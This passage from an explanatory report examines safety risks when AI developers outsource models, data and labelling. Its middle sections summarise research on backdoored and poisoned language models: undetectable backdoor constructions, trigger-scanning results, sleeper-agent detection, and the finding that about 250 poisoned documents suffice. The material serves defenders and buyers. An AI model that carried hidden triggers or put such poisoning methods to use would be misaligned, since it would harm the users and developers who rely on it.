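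Outsourcing dilutes competence in both parties. Contractors may send temporary or inexperienced workers who do not know the site, while the buyer loses people who do. Beale gives the example of a chemical reactor with a temperature probe at its base. Experienced staff know not to rely on that probe alone, because a layer of polymer often coats it. Nobody wrote this down, so the knowledge may disappear if the company replaces them with contractors. Beale also mentions an audit of the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, where contracting out had left the operator too weak technically to manage its own operations.

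Organisational differences can be dangerous even when both companies are competent. Milch and Laumann found that the two companies' staff may follow different working practices or distrust one another. Beale gives the example of a maintenance firm that usually works on shopping centres and may use methods on a chemical site that are acceptable only in its normal surroundings.

Small subcontractors have less money for training and find it harder to keep up with changing rules. They also have less to lose, because they can escape liability by going out of business. When there are many of them, the regulator cannot visit them all and may rely on big companies to police their own contractors.

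### When outsourcing works

In a book consisting mainly of close studies of daily work, Hayes and Tillement conclude that the safety of outsourced work depends on the situation, the quality of the interactions between buyer and contractor, and whether the organisation supports those interactions. They reject the idea that outsourcing is always good or always bad.

One chapter describes a nuclear plant outsourcing work that its own staff had been doing. The managers who made the decision were so far removed from these workers that the tender described the job poorly. Much of the job relied on knowledge that the staff had built up over the years, which is very hard to put into a contract. The chapter argues that a company has to outsource gradually, giving the old and new workers time to pass on skills and renegotiate their roles. It does not conclude that the plant should have kept the work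 in-house.

A second chapter on the nuclear industry shows that even careful planning can miss much of the work. French nuclear power plants fix the scope of maintenance four months before a shutdown, but many new tasks come up after that. In some cases contractors put in two or three times the planned effort, and people without the necessary qualifications sometimes did the work to meet the schedule.

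Close relationships between companies and their contractors can help safety, but someone still needs to check the work. In Japan, the operator of the bullet trains has worked with the same contractors for years, and every shortlisted contractor contributes to the design specification. *Sustaining safety across organizational boundaries* (2018), a study based on 14 interviews at a petroleum installation, links good working relations to long-term ties between companies, managers who spend time in the field, and the involvement of workers. But Hayes and Tillement report that the loosely managed boundaries in the Japanese approach appear to have contributed to the only serious bullet-train accident. Thommesen and colleagues also cite a study of the construction of Denver's airport in which cooperative relationships were associated with higher injury rates.

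### How far to trust this evidence

Many of the studies are qualitative. They are good at showing how a contract can lead to an accident, but they cannot measure how often it does. Accident inquiries have a similar limitation because they start from a failure. The NTSB had no reason to investigate the airlines that outsourced the same maintenance without a crash, so its findings cannot show whether outsourcing made crashes more common overall.

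The selection of cases can exaggerate the role of contracting. Milch and Laumann began with 50 Norwegian investigation reports on offshore incidents and kept the 22 in which problems between companies had contributed. They say they were not trying to measure how common such problems are. Contracting may also have played a part in the other 28, since the investigators' standard method did not specifically cover relations between companies. Beale thinks older inquiries often missed the role of contractors. An investigator might blame a chemical leak on a fitter's mistake, for example, without asking whether the fitter was a contractor or who was supervising the work.

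Contractors' workers often have more accidents than permanent staff, but Thommesen and colleagues note that companies tend to give contractors the more dangerous jobs. A higher injury rate could therefore be due to the type of work rather than the use of contractors.

Another problem is that much of the research is about injuries to workers, such as falls on building sites. Twelve of the papers that Thommesen and colleagues list are about construction, and they mark only 14 of the full list as mainly about outsourcing and safety. Milch and Laumann distinguish *occupational accidents* like these falls, which are fairly frequent and limited in reach, from *major accidents*, which are rare and affect a whole system. A contractor whose workers rarely fall could still send live oxygen generators to an airport. Evidence that outsourcing causes injuries is therefore only indirect evidence that it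 causes major accidents.

Thommesen and colleagues rightly caution that there is too little evidence to judge rigorously whether a problem or solution from one site would apply at another, although they doubt that the main problems are confined to individual sites. The mechanisms by which outsourcing affects safety seem more trustworthy than any estimate of the size of their effects, especially mechanisms such as unclear responsibilities and poor supervision, which recur in detailed accident inquiries.

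### Products and services in AI

None of these studies examines how companies build AI systems, so applying their findings to AI depends on similarities between the kinds of work. Thommesen and colleagues' distinction between products and services is a useful starting point. A buyer can, in principle, check the safety and quality of a standard product by examining it, but services are harder to monitor. An airline can measure a new bolt, but it must watch a mechanic work or trust a signature to know whether the mechanic followed every step of a procedure. Thommesen and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when a product is not standardised.

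Most of what AI developers buy falls into this grey area between products and services. A buyer can open and sample a file of labels, but the labels record thousands of small judgements, and a wrong judgement may look exactly like a right one. A training environment also arrives as finished software, but its grader reflects the vendor's view of what counts as good work. Access to a base model is even closer to a service, because the model stays with the supplier.

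A developer might wrongly treat these purchases as products because they look like products. It might then concentrate on acceptance tests and ask little about how the supplier chose its workers or settled doubtful cases. ValuJet's loading staff made a similar mistake in a much simpler setting when they accepted sealed boxes, relying on a ticket.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about *poorly described work* probably applies best to AI. Like the nuclear plant's tender, labelling instructions are written in advance by someone at a distance from the work, and the workers then meet cases the instructions do not cover, such as the word "stop" in the medical example. The nuclear plant at least had staff who knew the job and could have explained it, but a developer who outsources a new kind of labelling may have nobody who has done it.

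*Unclear responsibility* should carry over too, because it depends on how many companies are involved and how they divide the work, and has little to do with whether they handle chemicals or data. The medical firm might assume that the contractor checks for discontinued drugs during fine-tuning, while the contractor assumes that the labels already account for them. Each company would then leave the check to the other, as happened with the safety caps.

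*Economic pressure* plausibly affects data work, given its one-off assignments and competition on speed. But the lesson applies less directly, because a tired factory worker on piece rates may get hurt, whereas a tired labeller is more likely to make a mistake that harms someone else. Pilbeam and colleagues support the link between fatigue and mistakes in general terms, noting that fatigue can reduce concentration and lead to damaged products as well as injuries. However, nobody in the reviews measured the effect on data.

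AI developers face a harder choice about multi-tier contracting than the commission in Toulouse did. A developer could forbid its labelling firm to subcontract, so that it would at least know who was doing the work. But a strict ban would remove some of the flexibility that makes data companies attractive. The case for a ban is also weaker when the developer can find and correct mistakes before release, whereas a mistake at a chemical plant may cause an accident before anyone can correct it.

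Digital work is easier to repeat than physical work. A developer can have two people label the same transcript independently and compare the results, but an airline can't have two mechanics remove the same generator. But ValuJet's representative discovered the uncapped generators because he was in the workshop, and a developer that buys labels from a subcontractor abroad is unlikely to come across a problem by chance. AI developers may therefore find it easier than other industries do to check the results of outsourced work, but harder to see how it is done.

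The advice about *small subcontractors* applies to only part of the AI supply chain. It fits labelling subcontractors and young companies that sell training environments, which may lack the money for extensive checks. Suppliers of base models, however, are usually larger than their customers, as with the AI company and the medical firm. Much of the safety advice from other industries is for an *ordering party* with enough power to choose among bidders and set conditions, so it is of limited use to a small customer.

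*Loss of knowledge* also works differently for base models. Beale's chemical company loses knowledge that it once had, whereas most firms that license a base model never knew how to train one. They have less knowledge to lose, but they also lack experienced staff who could notice problems. A large AI developer that outsources its own data work or testing is more like the chemical company, because its engineers may gradually lose the ability to judge work that they used to do.

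A more basic difference is how well people understand the hazards. The generator's manufacturer knew how it could start a fire and how to prevent one, and the manual explained both. The accident happened because these precautions did not reach, or did not influence, the people handling the boxes. Even the supplier of a base model may not know which combination of training data and instructions will produce a dangerous answer. Companies can warn each other only about hazards that at least one of them has discovered, so AI developers should expect less from clear contracts and good paperwork than an airline could.

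The evidence is thinnest for the most complicated kind of outsourcing. Of the 43 studies that Pilbeam and colleagues could place in their framework, 42 were about routine tasks, which many suppliers could perform, and the other was about NASA. Simple labelling fits the routine category reasonably well, but training a base model clearly does not, and writing medical rubrics probably doesn't either. Other industries' experience is therefore a better guide to the firm that labels the transcripts than to the company that supplies the model.

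## Why can a buyer not simply inspect a model or dataset on delivery?

A buyer of labels or models can run an acceptance test, but a pass tells it less than it would tell a buyer of bolts. Suppose the foreign labelling firm in the medical example overlooked an allergy in one of every thousand transcripts. A clinician who read 100 transcripts at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of these errors, and would need to read roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is expensive but possible, and the clinician would recognise the error on sight. A model is harder to inspect because nobody can read its weights as a clinician reads a transcript, so the buyer has to judge it mainly by its answers to the questions the buyer thought to ask.

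### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues represent a supply chain as a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a component, which in their analysis means a model or a dataset. An arrow runs from one component to another made from it. The components used directly to make a model are its *parents*, and its *ancestors* are its parents, their parents and so on. Each component also has a function that describes how its maker made it from its parents, for example by fine-tuning a base model on a dataset.

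The fine-tuned model in the medical tool has two parents, the base model and the set of labelled transcripts. The AI company's training data and the hospitals' recordings are each two links away from it. Hopkins and colleagues use graphs like this to define three problems.

A component shows *non-modularity* if two different sets of functions, for the component and its ancestors, would produce the same behaviour in it. Nobody can then trace that behaviour back to its cause. If the medical tool lists a discontinued drug as current, the labels may not have reflected the word "stop", or the base model may never have used it. The finished notes would look the same either way, so the medical firm would not know which supplier to approach.

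Even if two different engines drive a car in the same way, a mechanic can tell them apart by lifting the bonnet. Inspecting the inside of a fine-tuned model is less helpful because base training and fine-tuning shaped the same weights. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup.

If the maker of a component knows its ancestors only up to *m* links away, the *hidden interactions* are those between more distant ancestors. Suppose the medical firm knows only its model's two parents. One hospital may have published some of the same consultations in a research collection, and the AI company may have trained on that collection. The model would then do unusually well on those consultations. If the firm used them in its acceptance test, it would overestimate how well the tool would work on new patients.

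In a chain where a different organisation is responsible for each component, *dispersed control* exists at a component if the upstream components within *m* links of it could change in a way that its own maker could not reverse. For example, the AI company might replace the base model with a version that handles Polish badly. The contractor could not restore the tool's performance for Polish-speaking patients by fine-tuning the new version on English transcripts.

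A single irreversible change is enough to meet this definition, so almost every firm that builds on someone else's base model probably meets it. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish the firms in the worst position from the rest. That depends on which changes their suppliers are likely to make and how much harm those changes would do. Inspecting a model on delivery doesn't protect a firm against these changes, because the supplier may make them later.

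### Explanations passed along a chain

A buyer that cannot examine an upstream model might ask the supplier to explain the model's outputs. Hopkins and colleagues studied how well this works when several suppliers explain their own models in turn. In their example of a hiring tool, one company's software reads scanned documents, a second company's extracts the relevant text, a third company's predicts the candidate's quality, and the hiring tool makes a recommendation. An employer may have to explain to an applicant why the tool rejected them.

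The study uses *local linear explanations*. To produce one, a company changes an input slightly in many ways, records how the output changes, and fits the straight-line rule that best matches the results. The rule gives each part of the input a weight, such as how much an extra year of experience raises an applicant's score. The company estimates these weights from a limited number of trials, so they always contain some error.

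In the study, each company explains only its own model. It then uses the chain rule from calculus to combine this explanation with the one it received from upstream, and passes the result on. Hopkins and colleagues compare this supply-chain explanation with an end-to-end one, which a single organisation with access to every model could compute directly.

Their theorem covers a single line of *d* models. It measures error as the sum of the squared differences between the estimated weights and the true ones. If *e* is the expected error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, then at the end of the chain:

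expected error ≤ C₃ᵈ⁻¹ × e + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃ᵈ⁻²)

Each further company multiplies the error it receives by up to C₃ and adds up to C₄ of its own. With one model there is no further company, so the formula's second term is zero. In an invented example, if C₃ is 2, C₄ is 0.1 and the starting error is 0.1, the bound is 0.1 for one model. It rises to 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 for two models and 8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 1.5 for four, which is fifteen times the starting error.

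The bound grows exponentially only if C₃ is greater than 1. C₃ depends on how strongly each model responds to changes in its inputs and how noisy each company's estimate is. With a C₃ of 0.5 and the same C₄, the bound would never exceed 0.2, however long the chain. The bound is a maximum, and a real chain may stay well below it, although Hopkins and colleagues construct a case that reaches it. They assume that the models respond smoothly to small changes, and that each company's errors are random, average zero and do not depend on anything upstream. Suppliers that all made the same mistake would violate the last assumption.

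The researchers also simulated supply chains in which a model could have several parents, using small three-layer neural networks and synthetic data with 12 features. They ran 50 trials with 100 inputs in each. As the chain became longer or each model had more parents, the direction of the supply-chain explanation differed more from that of the end-to-end one, and the typical squared error rose. Hopkins and colleagues then calculated how much a rejected applicant would have to change to get a different decision by following each explanation. Following the supply-chain explanation consistently required the larger change, so an applicant who trusted it would waste effort.

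This is good evidence for the mechanism, but not for the size of its effect in current products. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that their training conditions were not necessarily realistic, but argue that this does not matter because they were measuring explanations, not predictions. However, large language models work with text and are far bigger, and their suppliers do not normally give customers a table of weights for each answer. The researchers conclude that information of any kind needs care as it passes along a supply chain, which is sensible, but the theorem does not prove it for test reports or written documentation.

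Instead of relying on its suppliers' estimates, a company at the end of the chain can compute the end-to-end explanation itself by running the whole system hundreds or thousands of times on slightly different inputs. Hopkins and colleagues assume that companies will avoid this because it could raise the cost of using upstream models by several orders of magnitude. That assumption is reasonable for routine explanations, but a company could probably afford the extra runs for a handful of disputed decisions.

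### How a base model limits fine-tuning

The second study by Hopkins and colleagues shows that a supplier's choice can restrict a buyer even when the buyer appears to have reversed it. They used Waterbirds, a collection of images of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. Water birds appear more often on water, so a model may learn to classify a bird by its background. The researchers treated the background as a sensitive attribute, one that should not affect the prediction, like a job applicant's sex or race.

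They trained base models to recognise the birds while penalising them for treating the two backgrounds differently. They measured this difference using three fairness criteria. *Demographic parity* requires the model to classify the same share of images as water birds on both backgrounds. *Equalised false positive rate* requires it to produce false positives equally often on both, and *equalised odds* requires equal true positive rates as well. They varied the strength of the penalty and repeated the base training with 20 random seeds. They then fine-tuned each base model on separate images with a separate fairness penalty, training over 10,000 models in total.

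Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, whatever fairness criterion and penalty strength were used to train it. But the stronger the base model's fairness penalty, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost for a given level of fairness. The base model's criterion affected this trade-off more than the fine-tuning criterion did. Using the same criterion in both stages had no consistent advantage.

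The same paper suggests an explanation, using a mathematical model in which fine-tuning can only reweight the features that the base model has already learned. To undo the supplier's constraint, the buyer needs large weights, but its own fairness goal limits how large they can be. The buyer therefore has less room to pursue accuracy.

A buyer could easily miss this restriction. It can measure the fairness and accuracy of the model it receives, but it would have to fine-tune several base models and compare them to find out what it could have achieved with a different one.

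The experiment limits how far the result can be generalised in two ways. The researchers fine-tuned only the final layer of a fairly small image model, while a contractor who can adjust every layer has more freedom to override the supplier's choices. They also studied only fairness constraints. They believe other design choices, including the choice not to pursue fairness, have similar effects, so they do not present the result as an argument against fair base models.

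### Hidden faults that tests cannot find

A dishonest supplier could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a signal known to the supplier, called a *trigger*. Researchers have studied this risk in outsourced training since at least 2017, when Gu and colleagues published *BadNets*. Later researchers proposed ways to detect backdoors and others found ways to evade detection, but neither group could show that its methods had prevailed.

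*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a buyer could ever be sure of finding a backdoor in a model. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications that the company has not seen, and it is as accurate as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor, and secretly sells applicants advice on how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model will approve the loan.

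The first result applies when the bank can only send inputs and read the answers (*black-box* access). A supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models give different answers. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. More test cases would not help the bank, because the original model would give the same answers on every case the bank could feasibly find.

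The second result assumes that the buyer has *white-box* access, meaning it can examine every weight and all the training data. For certain simple models, the supplier can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient program can then distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Inspecting the dataset would not help either, because the supplier has not changed it.

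Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They also examine what a buyer could do without detecting it:

- **More training:** the buyer could train the model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, but their black-box backdoors can survive this.
- **Random noise:** the buyer could slightly alter every input before the model sees it. This works only if the buyer knows how large the supplier's secret changes are, and a supplier who expects the defence can plan around it.
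- **Verified training:** the supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed method with properly random numbers. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself.

Verified training is the most promising of these for a company that only rents computing power. It is much harder to apply when the buyer also needs the supplier's expertise. The medical firm hired its contractor partly to decide how to fine-tune the model, so it has no method of its own to check the contractor's work against.

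The white-box proof is much narrower than the black-box one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, while modern language models have many layers. The backdoor may also give the supplier little power. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an outsider without the key could be even better than the supplier at finding harmful inputs for one of the 2022 constructions.

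Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, and their backdoor does give the supplier a large advantage, the ability to find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Even a buyer with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guess whether the backdoor is there. But the proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Other researchers have a construction that works for language models, but it depends on a form of cryptography that is still impractical.

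So nobody has proved that a supplier could practically hide a backdoor in a large language model from a buyer who has the weights. But many buyers do not have the weights. A customer that can only send requests to a base model is limited to black-box checks, where the proof that backdoors can be hidden is strongest. This does not show that suppliers are likely to plant backdoors, which would be risky for a company with a reputation to lose, but it does mean that a buyer still has to trust the supplier after a clean test result.

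### Removing a fault without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate it with a faulty program for addition that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. If a user asks directly for the sum of *x* and *y*, that question may be one of the 15%. The user can instead pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user can make an error very unlikely without learning which questions the program gets wrong.

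The same approach can provably neutralise even undetectable backdoors in some models, and the buyer needs only black-box access. The proofs require nothing of the supplier, but they do require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as one close to a linear or polynomial formula or a shallow decision tree. The approach works for addition because anyone can split one sum into several random sums and reassemble the answer, but there is no known way to split a doctor's consultation into random consultations and reassemble the correct note. The medical firm therefore cannot yet use this defence, though the research is encouraging.

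### Searching language models for triggers

For language models, buyers have to rely on experiments, which have had mixed results so far. The longest-running effort is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019. Its teams found two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. One was to look for statistical oddities in the weights, which was quick but worked best on small models when there were others to compare them with. The other was to work backwards from the model to the trigger, which took more computing but was arguably more successful.

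*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes large language models as an unsolved security problem. There are too many possible texts to search for a trigger, and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Removing a backdoor is also unsolved, because defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that the model is clean. The teams found that training without any tampering can produce similar weaknesses. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. A buyer therefore has reason to look for hidden triggers even if it trusts its supplier completely.

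Papers on newer methods report better results in narrower tests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) claims 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms. The method measures how far a model's answers drift from a baseline of safe behaviour, and adds questions with known answers as a further check. Its developers produced this figure themselves, using an existing implementation of a backdoored model. The method also depends on a trustworthy baseline, which a buyer of an unfamiliar model may not have.

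Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised in training, then searches those examples for recurring phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in twenty. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

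*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that models will readily reveal such examples. It reports drawing 512 short texts, without a prompt, from a model with a hidden behaviour concerning Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the behaviour. The test covered a single backdoor and only the sampling step, so it does not contradict Microsoft's figures, but it does suggest that a buyer might have to generate a great deal of text to find anything.

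*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to a buyer's. The person checking the model has its weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version for comparison and does not know whether there is a backdoor. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers were a single word, such as "pls", while others were a style of slang or any discussion of a particular famous person.

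Three automated searches for text that would set off the unwanted behaviour found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training without using the backdoor, but never found the planted trigger. A simpler method worked much better. The researchers tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time on some 150 prompts and ranked each by how often it produced the behaviour. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked.

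But the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves. A buyer could find a one-word trigger by trying a model's entire vocabulary, but a two-word trigger could be any of 576 million ordered pairs if the vocabulary has 24,000 words, and a trigger that is a style of slang would not be on a word list. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

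Another option is to monitor the model for the backdoor while it is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, without information about the trigger. Researchers had built the backdoors into these models for the experiments, so a real attacker's backdoor might be harder to detect. Like most of the other methods, this one also requires access to the model's internals. The medical firm could not use it on a base model that runs on the AI company's servers, and would have to ask the AI company to do so.

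### Faults between components

Even a perfect scanner would not have caught the warfarin error, because no single component contained it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls it a *cascade* when components act on one another's outputs so that their effects build up. One component can amplify, weaken or cancel what another does.

One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside AI service classifies all of this as a mental health crisis, so a crisis plan goes to the company's server. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply to fit the plan. The employee's remark about a stressful day is now a high-priority case with a formal report.

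Each component could have passed its own test. The database retrieved relevant messages, and the language model wrote a reply that suited the crisis plan it received. The outside service might have a good record with messages from people seeking help, but its developers may never have tested it on a passing remark combined with weeks of complaints about work. The database's supplier would have had no reason to consider how a crisis detector would classify the messages.

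Neumann and Singh argue that current evaluations tend to miss such faults. Tests of base models measure general abilities under controlled conditions. Tests of components, such as safety filters, usually change only one component. Tests of complete applications can reveal an unnecessary crisis report, but they often cannot show which combination of components caused it. They can also miss a fault if the relevant components never run. For example, a tester who sends the chatbot only cheerful messages will not see what happens after the outside service detects a crisis.

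Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. A system with five components and three possible settings for each has 243 combinations, even with the same user input. Access to the base model's weights would help with only one of the five components, because the buyer may still be unable to inspect the software around an open model.

Neumann and Singh present an argument with examples, not an experiment, so they cannot say how often cascades cause harm. They go too far in calling unintended failures inevitable once components interact in ways that nobody can observe. Many such interactions are probably harmless, and testing the complete system will catch some of the harmful ones. Their argument better supports testing the complete system as well as its parts, particularly with inputs that make the components interact.

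The growing use of AI agents, which carry out tasks by choosing and using other software, makes inspection on delivery harder. An agent may search for an outside service during a task and pick one that its developer has never used. That part of the supply chain forms only while the system is running, so the buyer cannot inspect it on delivery.

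## What does a developer lose control of when others supply its training data?

A developer can delete a bad example from supplied training data once someone has found it, but it has much less control over how the examples were made, including who wrote them, what instructions the writers followed, and what they did when the instructions made no sense. Because the developer chooses the data before the model exists, it should have more time to check the data than to check an outside service that an agent picks mid-task. But the files are usually too large for anyone to read, and many of the faults that matter are not visible in them.

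### What the buyer can see

Developers get five main kinds of data from outside, and each hides something different.

| Kind of data | What the buyer receives | What usually stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web collections | Text, images or a list of links | Who made each item, on what terms, and whether someone planted it |
| Crowd labels | The labels, and perhaps a figure for how often labellers agreed | The instructions the labellers actually read, and whether they used a language model |
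| Expert-written answers | Answers, grades and rubrics | How long the experts had, and where they disagreed |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | The software, the tasks and often the grader | Ways to score well without doing the task |
| Text from another company's model | The text | The model's faults, and the instructions it had when it wrote the text |

A supplier could disclose some of the information in the last column. A labelling firm, for example, knows which subcontractors it hired and can ask them for the instructions they used. For web pages, often nobody has the information.

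### Missing sources and illegal images

Many different groups may handle a web page before a developer trains on it. A crawler copies the page, researchers select it for a dataset, and others merge that dataset with several more and publish the result under a new name. The record of where the page came from can disappear at any of these steps.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, traces datasets to their origins. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), covered more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and that the error rate for licences was over 50%. The group's later audit of nearly 4,000 datasets, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2024), found that fewer than a third had a restrictive licence,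 yet over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with restrictions on commercial use. A developer that reads only the dataset's licence will often believe it has permissions that the original authors never gave.

Not knowing where training data came from creates legal risk and also makes faults harder to correct. If a developer finds a page of dangerous medical advice in its data but doesn't know which website the page came from, it can remove that page but not everything else from the same site.

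A dataset whose sources nobody has checked can contain illegal material, as LAION-5B did. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released the dataset in 2022 as a list of more than five billion links to images with their captions. In December 2023 Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that it contained 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a new version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

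By then developers had already trained image generators on parts of LAION-5B, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. Withdrawing a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. The developers could hardly have checked the images themselves, because possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime and the most reliable way to find it is to compare files with databases that child-protection organisations control.

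### A few hundred poisoned documents

LAION's collectors gathered illegal images by accident, but someone could plant harmful material deliberately. *Data poisoning* means adding examples to training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend, such as a backdoor. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models difficult to poison because their datasets are so big.

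Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the text, to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

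One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

A developer would be very unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents by sampling a collection of 260 billion tokens. If the documents average 1,000 tokens each, about one in a million is poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

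The experiment tested only a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, and a subtler one might take more examples. The largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through a great deal of later training, which could weaken a backdoor. An attacker would still have to get the documents past collectors' spam and duplicate filters, without knowing which pages the collectors will choose.

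That last obstacle is much smaller for a supplier of fine-tuning data. A labelling subcontractor may write thousands of the examples, and the developer intends to train on nearly all of them, so a dishonest employee of the subcontractor would not need to guess what a crawler will collect. The study therefore gives developers a good reason to find out who wrote their fine-tuning data, even if they can do little to control data from the web.

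### Instructions that change on the way down

Most bad labels probably come from honest people who misunderstood what the buyer wanted. In the medical example, the seller asks for every allergy in the transcripts. The main labelling firm's workers are not clinicians, so it tells them to mark any medicine that "caused a reaction". The subcontractor translates this for its own staff as any medicine that made the patient feel ill. A patient who says that penicillin upset their stomach is then labelled as allergic to it in the training data, and the finished tool may learn to record the same allergy for similar patients. A doctor who trusts the note could needlessly avoid the best antibiotic.

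Both firms were trying to make the task clearer. The usual check, having two people label the same transcript, catches individual slips but would miss this problem, because both people would follow the same altered instruction and agree with each other. The seller can catch a shared misunderstanding only by having its own clinicians label a sample without seeing the subcontractor's version of the instruction.

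Researchers have described data labelling in detail but have rarely followed one instruction through every firm in a chain, so it is hard to say how often the meaning changes. There is better evidence that the instructions are difficult to follow. For *Inside the AI Factory* (2023), the journalist Josh Dzieza signed up to label clothes in photographs and received 43 pages of rules. Workers had to label leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armour. They often did not know what the finished system was for, so they could not use its purpose to decide cases the rules did not cover.

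### Labellers who use language models

A developer that buys human-written training data may receive some that a language model wrote. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed or pasted their text, and trained a program to recognise summaries written by a language model. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model for the task.

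The study covered only 44 workers, and language models are especially good at summarising. The figure is therefore weak evidence about work such as outlining objects in photographs. But models have improved a great deal since 2023, so workers are probably more tempted to use them now.

A second study by the same researchers and others, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), found that workers used a model about 30% of the time. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half. The model-written summaries were good but resembled one another. A buyer that checked only quality would accept them and lose the variety of human judgement it had paid for.

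For the medical firm, privacy could be the more urgent problem. A labeller who pastes a transcript into a public chatbot sends a patient's consultation to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. The labels would look normal, so neither the firm nor the hospital would have reason to suspect a leak.

### Deadlines, pay and silence

Working conditions can cause mistakes in the data and discourage workers from reporting them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows a communications expert who writes and grades material for a leading AI developer through an intermediary. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that took longer. The number of workers on the project also tripled, so they had to compete for tasks.

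An expert in this position has good reason to submit a doubtful answer on time instead of looking it up, and to use a language model. The buyer sees that the work has become faster and cheaper, but may not see that, because of its own deadline, "expert-written" data may now include unchecked or model-generated answers. This is one worker's account and does not measure quality, though it is consistent with findings about economic pressure in other industries.

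Experts may find it even harder to report a problem than to avoid one. The expert in Bianet's account withheld her real name because of confidentiality clauses in her contract. Futurism, citing a *New York Magazine* investigation, reports that Mercor does not tell its experts whose model they are training and that contracts often end without warning. An expert who notices that a rubric rewards unsafe advice cannot contact a developer whose name she does not know. She can tell a manager at Mercor, but the developer will hear about the problem only if the manager passes it on. She may also prefer not to complain if she expects her contract to end at any time.

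Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since they do not want competitors to learn what they are working on. But a developer could keep its name secret and still let workers report problems to it directly, for instance through an anonymous form attached to each task.

### Environments that reward the wrong behaviour

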